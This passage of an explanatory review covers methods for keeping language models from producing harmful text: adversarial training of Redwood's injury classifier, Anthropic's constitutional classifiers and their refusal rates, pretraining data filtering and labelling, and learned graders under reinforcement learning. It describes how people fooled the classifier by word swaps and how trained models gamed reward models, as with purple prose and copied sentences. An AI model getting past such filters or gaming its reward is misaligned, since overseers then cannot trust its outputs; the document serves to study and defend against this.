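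The classifier had not learned the adversarial examples it trained on. The team also tested it at an ordinary threshold of 50%, where it rejects a snippet only if it rates an injury as more likely than not. It accepted more than 99% of the tool-made attacks in the validation set, although people had labelled most attacks of this kind injurious. Training had apparently raised the scores of many such snippets above the strict threshold of about 0.2%, which would explain the doubled attack times, but the classifier still rated nearly all of them as probably harmless. A strict threshold can therefore make a classifier appear to have learned to recognise something when its scores have risen only slightly.

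The classifier also still made blatant mistakes. Redwood's Nate Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the tool on a gentle conversation about flowers and a garden, and got the classifier to accept a next sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The rest of the sentence is about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, because Thomas had repeatedly swapped words for whichever replacement lowered the score most.

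The contractors had rarely written anything so blatant. Their instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, which is easiest when the injury is ambiguous. The classifier therefore had little chance to learn from blatant cases. The severity ratings are also weaker evidence of the classifier's strength, since the attacks may have been milder more because of the instructions than because of the classifier.

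Even the doubled attack time may overstate the improvement. dmz suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and a classifier can learn to flag a trick without getting better at recognising injuries. The final test could not rule this out, because the attackers used the same kind of tool as in the third round of training.

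Ziegler thought the team had made too many avoidable mistakes to conclude that adversarial training fails. One remedy would be to reward contractors for the most blatant injury they could get past the classifier, and another would be to retrain the classifier far more often. The team updated it only once while contractors were collecting attacks with the final tool. If the team had retrained it after every small batch, each trick would soon have stopped working. Contractors would have had to keep finding new ones, until their attacks looked just like ordinary stories and the classifier could no longer rely on style.

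The most far-reaching proposal, from dmz, was to change the task by counting only vividly described injuries and making a trained generator the final product. The existing classifier could fail because it didn't understand a scene, and fixing some of those failures with a larger model would teach researchers little about controlling a capable system. Under the new task, a weak generator would almost never describe an injury vividly by accident. One that did would need to know how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid describing them. Training a generator would have brought back the second step of the 2021 plan. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler added that developers should train against a wider definition than the one they test against, to leave a margin of safety.

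Redwood did not try any of this on stories. When a reader asked why the project was over, Ziegler said that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a program can check.

Another reader, Quintin Pope, tested the exploding-eyes snippet on GPT-3. The model missed the injury when Pope asked about it directly, but found it reliably when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he wasn't surprised a different model got the example right, since the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier, and that the important question was how easily someone could fool the other model with the same tools. Pope pointed out that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so the example didn't fool only Redwood's classifier. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't provide a score on which to set a strict threshold. Pope suggested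 asking several times and rejecting the text if enough answers mention an injury.

### Where to look for a classifier's mistakes

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of the classifier's mistakes, and random labelling rarely finds any. Redwood's labellers went through 100,033 snippets to find two or three per classifier. Shlegeris argued that there is "no free lunch" in looking for them more cleverly. If a developer has a method for picking out snippets that the classifier has probably got wrong, they could also run it while the filter is in use and reject whatever it picks out. The method would then be part of the classifier, and the developer would need another way to find the combined system's mistakes.

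For example, a second model might flag snippets that the classifier accepts. A developer could send those snippets to labellers, but could also just combine the two models. Likewise, if an acceptance is suspect after a long run of rejections, the filter can become stricter as rejections accumulate.

Shlegeris still thought such methods were useful because running several models on every output may cost too much. A developer can instead run the models together during training, label what they find, and train one cheaper classifier on the labelled examples.

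Human labels also add information that no combination of existing models contains. Filan raised this with Ziegler, whose paper had advised against training a model to write adversarial examples. Filan said that the classifier learns something new if people label what such a model writes. Ziegler agreed that the team had overstated its case, but still doubted that a model with the same knowledge as the classifier could learn to fool it reliably.

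Redwood had tried something similar, rewarding a language model for snippets on which two classifiers gave very different answers. Often they disagreed because one classifier had raised a false alarm, not because the other had missed something. The model also kept producing similar snippets.

Shlegeris made one exception to the no-free-lunch rule, for labelling snippets that only just pass the filter. Suppose the filter accepts a snippet only if the classifier rates it at least 99% likely to be safe, and that these ratings are accurate. Then 9 in 1,000 snippets rated 99.1% safe are injurious, compared with 1 in 1,000 of those rated 99.9% safe. Labelling the borderline snippets therefore finds nine times as many mistakes for the same effort.

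One reader of the post disagreed and said that labellers should concentrate on snippets that the classifier rates 50% safe, because those labels are the most informative. Another replied that the filter already rejects such snippets, so confirming that one is injurious changes nothing, whereas lowering an injurious snippet's rating from 99.1% to 98.9% prevents a failure. The first reader answered that a snippet either describes an injury or does not, so a 50% rating reflects only the classifier's uncertainty. Training on the cases where it is least certain should improve its ability to tell injuries from harmless text in general, including near the threshold.

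The disagreement is about how broadly a label improves the classifier's judgement of other snippets. If it helps only with very similar ones, labellers should label snippets near the threshold. If it helps more broadly, they may do better to label the most confusing ones. Redwood's experience slightly supports the second view. Ziegler told Filan that labelling snippets on which several classifiers disagreed had improved the classifier more per label, though the gain was too small to include in the paper.

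Ziegler and colleagues also designed training objectives that gave more weight to scores near the threshold. Under the usual objective, raising an injurious snippet's score from 1% to 2% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, but with a threshold of 2%, only the first change would affect what the filter does. Classifiers trained with the new objectives behaved almost exactly like the earlier ones, though the team kept no rigorous data on these trials.

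### Filters in commercial use

Companies now put classifiers on the outputs of commercial chatbots, where a false positive usually means a refusal instead of another draft.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model generates examples of each, and the classifiers learn from them. One classifier checks the user's request. A second scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

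Anthropic tuned an early version for safety above all, and that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Redwood's filter rejected an even larger share of drafts and readers didn't much mind, but no company could offer a chatbot that refuses almost half of its users' requests.

For a later version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives. On one collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers were allowed to raise the rate by at most half a percentage point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful exchanges within those limits. Redwood had set its threshold similarly, by deciding how large a downside was acceptable and being as strict as that allowed, but it could accept a far higher rate of false positives.

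The developers also greatly expanded the list of harmless content. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, but the guarded model blocked over 95% of test attempts to extract forbidden information, compared with 14% for the model alone.

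*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that removes most of that overhead by working in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides. A false positive at the first stage only uses some extra computation, as a rejected draft did at Redwood, so developers can again make that stage very cautious.

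In the final design, the low-compute stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot has already computed internally while writing its answer. This resembles a classifier that Redwood proposed but did not build, which would have shared the generator's network. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

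In December 2025 this system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The larger classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the traffic it received. The table compares this design with three earlier ones.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
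|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4.0 and an 87% drop in refusals. The 87% figure is based on comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025 for a system with different thresholds and a different list of forbidden content. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, while compute fell by much more. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

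A refusal rate of 0.05% is also an average over traffic that is mostly unrelated to weapons. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Students and chemists therefore probably receive far more than their share of the mistaken refusals.

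## The case for filtering or labelling the training text

An output filter doesn't change the generator, so some researchers would rather apply the classifier to the pretraining text. The generator learned to write about injuries by imitating stories in that text in which people get hurt.

The case for filtering or labelling rests on the premise that it is better to keep a model from learning a behaviour than to make it unlearn the behaviour afterwards. Later training can teach a model to refuse a request or change the subject, but the model tends to retain what it learned in pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, sum this up as "alignment is not unlearning", where alignment means training a finished model to behave as people want. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, anyone who can retrain a model can usually undo safeguards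 added by later training within several hundred training steps.

Researchers disagree about whether to delete unwanted text or keep it and label it. Those who keep it think a model has to learn what bad text looks like to avoid writing it.

### Putting the score into the training objective

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared standard pretraining with five objectives that use a classifier's score. They split each document into segments s₁ to sₙ, which are sentences or lines of code, and give each segment a score r(sᵢ), where higher is better. Write hᵢ for everything in the document before segment i, and π for the model's probabilities. Standard pretraining maximises

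> the sum of log π(sᵢ|hᵢ) over all segments

so the model learns to predict good and bad segments alike.

Filtering keeps the same sum but drops whole documents that score badly on average:

> the sum of log π(sᵢ|hᵢ) if the average of r(sᵢ) is above t, and 0 otherwise

The researchers discard documents whose average score is above a threshold, and train on the remaining ones more than once to make up for the loss. A document-level average can hide a bad sentence. If a story has 100 sentences, and the injury classifier rates one of them 95% likely to describe an injury and the others 0.1%, the average is only about 1%. A filter that discards stories averaging over 2% would keep this one, and the model would train on the sentence that probably describes an injury.

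Conditional training keeps every document and puts a marker cᵢ before each segment, "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it does not:

> log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

The model still learns to write about injuries, but it learns to do so after a "bad" marker. People using the model begin the prompt with a "good" marker instead.

In theory, conditional training has the same target as segment-by-segment filtering. After a "good" marker, a model that fitted the marked text perfectly would write from the filtered distribution q, with human-written text in place of the generator's drafts. But conditional training gives the model more text to learn from than filtering does, and the model also has to learn how good and bad segments differ.

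Unlikelihood training also keeps the bad segments, but pushes their probability down:

> the sum of log π(sᵢ|hᵢ) over good segments, plus α times the sum of log(1 − π(token|text before it)) over every token in the bad segments

The constant α sets the strength of the unlikelihood term. Filtering is thus the pretraining counterpart of screening, and unlikelihood training is the counterpart of a penalty. The second sum includes every token in a bad segment, even "the" and "her", so the model also learns to avoid harmless words.

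The last two objectives weight segments by their scores. Reward-weighted regression multiplies log π(sᵢ|hᵢ) by exp(r(sᵢ)/β), so higher-scoring segments count for more. A model that fit this objective perfectly would reproduce the training text reweighted by exp(r/β), which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted score at that point in the text, so a segment counts for more only if it scores above that prediction.

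### What the 2023 comparison found

Korbak's team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each and gave them three tasks. The first was to avoid toxic language, as scored by Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. The second was to avoid personal data such as names and phone numbers, which the tool Scrubadub finds with fixed patterns and a name recogniser. The third was to write Python code that follows a published style guide, which a program can check. Only the first task closely resembles the injury problem.

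Conditional training did best on toxicity, cutting the average score of 4,096 samples by about 92%, from 0.0141 under standard pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks, but on personal data and code it moved the model's probabilities furthest from those of GPT-3. The researchers used this distance as a rough guide to general ability, but it was not always reliable. Filtering was the only one of the five methods that matched standard pretraining when the models had 100 attempts at each programming problem.

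Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. The model it trained for the toxicity task also became very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, possibly in part because the method affects harmless tokens too. The two weighted methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. Over ten rounds, conditional training and filtering generally resisted these prompts best, although unlikelihood training did better than both on toxicity. The attacks were still becoming more effective against every method when the search ended.

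To test the premise, Korbak's team compared models trained with markers from the start with models that trained normally first and got markers later. On personal data, the average score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 when markers began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered the last tenth of training. Even a tenth of training was far more than developers usually devoted to this kind of correction at the time.

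These numbers have two limitations. Detoxify both marked the training text and scored the results, so the 92% drop is in toxicity as measured by Detoxify. The study also tested only very small models and did not include the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, which is the subject of most of the newer disagreement. Google soon tried similar markers on part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, with good results on toxicity.

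### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers today mostly use the simpler method. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters that removed sexual and similar content and scrubbed sensitive personal data. Beam's developers plan to add separate filters for individual kinds of harm.

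The best evidence for removal comes from filters aimed at knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data. The team tried six kinds of classifier, from a list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. They compared most of them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

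Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They then tried adding Claude as a second step. The combined filter failed, and the model trained on its output showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. This may be because language models wrote the test documents, which look different from real web pages. Chen and colleagues also suspect that harm of this kind is hard to define in a prompt and easier to teach by example.

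Filtering with the small classifier alone cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The researchers found no significant loss on harmless science, prose, code or general knowledge. But the result is modest, because even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. The researchers did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

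O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme. The first stage of their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The second stage used a classifier to clear the harmless documents among those flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

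However, O'Brien's team used the classifier in only one version of the filter, for the last 50 billion tokens. For the other 500 billion, they deleted everything that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of documents. A word list can find most papers about dangerous viruses, because it is hard to write one without naming the viruses, but it can't detect that Mara's brother fell. The experiment therefore strongly supports removing text but provides only weak evidence about learned classifiers.

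The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but no better than chance on one form of the biology test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid those later safeguards, but did not affect the filtered models.

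However, the filtered models could answer questions about a paper as well as the unfiltered ones when the researchers put its abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. None of the defences they tried worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material, since the biology, chemistry and computer security dataset they drew on, along with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create.

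Deleting whole documents also discards harmless text and misses short dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.894, uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or kept them in the text without training the model to predict them.

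The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The figure for document filtering was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not lower them in other subjects.

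The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by catching nearly all the medical text, but the model then learns other subjects less well. Larger models recovered more of that loss because they could learn enough from the harmless text that remained.

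Chen and colleagues object to conditional training because a model trained on weapon-making instructions marked "bad" still learns how to make the weapon, and a user may find a prompt that brings those instructions out. The same concern makes it attractive to remove such text from the training data.

### Keeping the unwanted text

Some researchers have found that toxic language in training text has the opposite effect from what supporters of filtering would expect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so any difference between the models had to come from the added text.

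They suggested that a network trained on few examples of toxicity does not represent it as a separate direction in its internal activations. Toxicity then overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages them too. More examples would make it easier to isolate. Simple classifiers applied to the network's activations did detect toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

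To reduce toxicity, the researchers used steering, which shifts some of the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. The last column gives the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
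| Clean text, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model steered the same way, and its prediction error was almost the same. The very low figures in the last row are less impressive, because steering that hard made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan text began to shrink beyond 10%.

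The effect also depended on the later training. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, adding 10% 4chan text reduced the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. The researchers also tried two older labelling methods similar to conditional training. These reduced the ToxiGen score to 22 and 19 but hardly changed the other score, so Korbak's large improvement did not carry over to every test.

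Maini and colleagues kept the information in unsafe text but changed how it was presented. They scored web text for safety from 0 to 5 with a language model and a smaller classifier, and used the more severe score. Another model rewrote moderately unsafe passages with an explanation of what was wrong. For instance, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

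They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations, taught them all to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Even harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
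| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers and a safer way of choosing words | about 8% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model five points worse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The later rows are harder to interpret because each also adds new text written by a language model. A good example of refusing may help the model even if the unsafe original would not have harmed it.

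The last row combines two changes. During pretraining, the researchers scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages. As the model generated text, a search procedure called SafeBeam kept several possible continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to that marker. SafeBeam filters the output, using the model itself as the classifier. When the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests, which again favours introducing it early.

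Introducing safety interventions at the start of pretraining is not always best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, adding the rewritten text, refusals and markers from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. Straight after pretraining, the models that began at 20% or 60% were the safest when generating text in the ordinary way, and the model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. SafeBeam worked best with markers from the start, probably because the model had more practice connecting them with harm. The researchers belong to the same group as Maini, so their confirmation of the earlier finding is not fully independent.

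*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the marker after the passage instead of before it. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier judges each stretch of about 100 words, and its verdict goes into the text immediately afterwards. An "unsafe" verdict is followed by a signal to stop writing. The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if necessary, whereas in conditional training the marker indicates what kind of text to write next.

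They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens. It recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that learned to give verdicts only after pretraining, but it raised slightly more false alarms. When attackers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while Maini's model complied with more than 75%.

That 7% depends on the company keeping control of the model. In the test, the company mixed some of its own safety examples into the attacker's training data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, the figure rose to 79.5%. O'Brien's filtered models had neither measure, since they were meant to be released for anyone to retrain.

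### Can both sides be right?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sides have been trying to remove different things. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Toxicity and willingness to help with a harmful request don't depend on particular facts, so a model can develop them from harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

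Rathi and Radford found some support for this when they taught their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with placeholders refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. They think it only had to detect unfamiliar words. A model trained without insults couldn't recognise them this way, because it has still seen nearly all the words they use. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The support is incomplete, though, because a model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

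Models can also rebuild removed knowledge from harmless text, as Li, Tang and colleagues showed in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They treated saying that a drug causes heart failure as acceptable, since a patient may need to know, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure as harmful. A small model trained without any statements of the harmful kind still learned to answer such questions by reversing the permitted statements. It answered them in 31% of cases when attackers wrote the first word of its reply, and in 43% after harmless fine-tuning.

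The researchers could prevent this by removing every mention of a dangerous effect, but accuracy on harmless questions then fell from 73% to 54%. With Safety Reflection Pretraining, accuracy was 75% and the two attacks succeeded 8% and 2% of the time. So the useful distinction is probably whether a model can piece together the removed material from the remaining text, which is more often possible for attitudes than for virology.

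By that test, injuries in stories are a poor target for removal. "She has never forgiven herself for taking that call" contains nothing a filter would remove, and a generator could learn to write it from stories about missed job offers and stories about ladders. Markers look more promising, provided the classifier can follow the scene. None of these experiments tested either method on injuries.

Filtering the training text reduces an unwanted tone in a model that people use straight after pretraining. Korbak's filtered models were less toxic than the unfiltered ones, and before steering, Li and Chen's clean model was less toxic than the one trained with 4chan text. The evidence against filtering comes from models that developers then trained further or steered, and nearly all models in commercial use have had further training.

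So far the comparison relies on experiments that differ in too many ways. O'Brien's team tested the knowledge of 6.9-billion-parameter models, while Maini's tested the behaviour of 1.7-billion-parameter models. A fairer test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and an equal amount of virology text from another, train the same model on each, and count the retraining steps needed to restore the toxic behaviour in one and the virology knowledge in the other. If both took the same number of steps, the proposed explanation would be wrong.

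The case for filtering would also fail, at least in practice, if larger models could routinely work out the facts removed from their training text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models that learn from a handful of examples or look things up, both of which today's leading models can do.

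A third test would use material that combines knowledge and attitude. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or cheat in training, hoping to make models both less able and less inclined to do so. If the explanation is right, the reduced ability would last but the reduced inclination would not.

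## The case for rewarding the model with a learned grader

Developers can also apply people's judgement after pretraining by using a learned grader's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The main argument for this is efficiency, since a filter discards drafts every time somebody uses the system, whereas a well-trained model writes something acceptable on the first attempt. Redwood planned to train its story generator this way but never did.

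Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) make this argument about best-of-n in *BOND*. Best-of-n takes about n times as much compute as writing one draft. With n = 16, the system discards 15 drafts for every answer, so after about 133,000 answers it has discarded two million, as many as OpenAI researchers used for an entire training run in 2019. Each training draft takes more compute than a discarded one, because the developer also has to update the model's weights, but a popular chatbot would soon save as much compute as the training used.

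One method trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, and can do so in small steps. Once the model has learned to write as well as the best of two original drafts, the best of two new drafts is equivalent to the best of four original ones. Ten perfect rounds would match the best of 1,024 original drafts.

The other argument is that when the model starts to exploit a learned reward, developers can repair it by collecting fresh judgements and updating the grader. The main question about the approach is whether this works well enough.

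Some researchers would combine training with best-of-n, giving up the compute saved by dropping best-of-n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training the model specifically for use with best-of-n. The model then needs only one good draft among the n, so its writing can be more varied.

### Learned rewards for stories

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) were the first to apply the approach to language models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, on a task close to the ladder story. Daniel Ziegler, who later led the injury paper at Redwood, was then at OpenAI. The team gave a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters short excerpts from books and had it write the next 24 tokens. For each excerpt, labellers saw four continuations and picked the happiest or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. The team trained a reward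 model on these choices and optimised the generator against it with a KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the model trained with only 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained against a ready-made classifier of positive Amazon reviews, so collecting judgements on the task itself was worthwhile. The judgements were noisy, with two labellers picking the same happiest continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

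The same work showed two ways the method can fail. When the team used the review classifier as the reward without the KL penalty, the model wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The second failure came from the labels. On a summarisation task, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The grader had learned what the labellers rewarded, so retraining it on more such labels would not help.

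Developers now train models on whole stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging creativity and agrees with people's judgements 68% of the time. A model trained with this reward wrote better stories overall than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) objects that a trained reward model can become less reliable as the generator's writing moves away from the reward model's training examples. The paper instead uses a stronger general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the grader, with a written list of criteria. Training a 9-billion-parameter model cost just under $500, including about $60 for grading. In a small blind test with two annotators, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win.

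They also fine-tuned the same model on about 1,400 human-written stories, which lowered its score on their criteria, as judged by GPT-5.4, from 18.5 to −60.6. Reinforcement learning raised the original score to 49.7, or to 52.1 when each group of drafts included one human story. For this task, rewarding the model's own attempts worked far better than fine-tuning it on good examples.

But a strong grader can be exploited too. Rajendhran and colleagues found that models trained to satisfy the positive criteria wrote purple prose, so they added a deduction for overwrought language. Shorter stories also scored too high because they gave the grader fewer sentences to criticise. Even after corrections for both problems, the annotators found some of the final model's language too heavy and noticed contradictory details.

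### How a reward wears out

Measuring over-optimisation takes more human judgements than researchers can easily buy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. The researchers used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons. They optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the large one.

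Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score closely followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

> best-of-n: d(α − βd)

> reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's errors reduce the gain later. The values of α and β depend on both the method and the grader. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

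The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all of its gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses all of its gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

As an invented example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 drafts. The gain disappears at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion drafts. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n becomes impractical long before it can erase the gain. A training run has no such limit and can reach divergences of several hundred.

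KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same improvement. When they plotted the gold score against the small grader's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the grader's training data. For example, a grader may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. Random errors in the grader can't explain the fall. If the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any rise in the grader's score is real. True quality then rises more slowly than the grader's score,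 but it never falls.

Larger graders had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

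Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, and that correcting for answer length did not prevent the problem. Filters are affected too, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) offers a rule for choosing n, the number of answers sampled, that allows for uncertainty in the estimates and guarantees that selection does no worse than the original model.

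### How much fresh feedback helps

Gao's formula also gives an estimate of what repairs are worth. Suppose the developer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new grader on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k times the gain from a stage of length d/k:

> k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of repairing the grader. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four.

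Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repairs over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter model and a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

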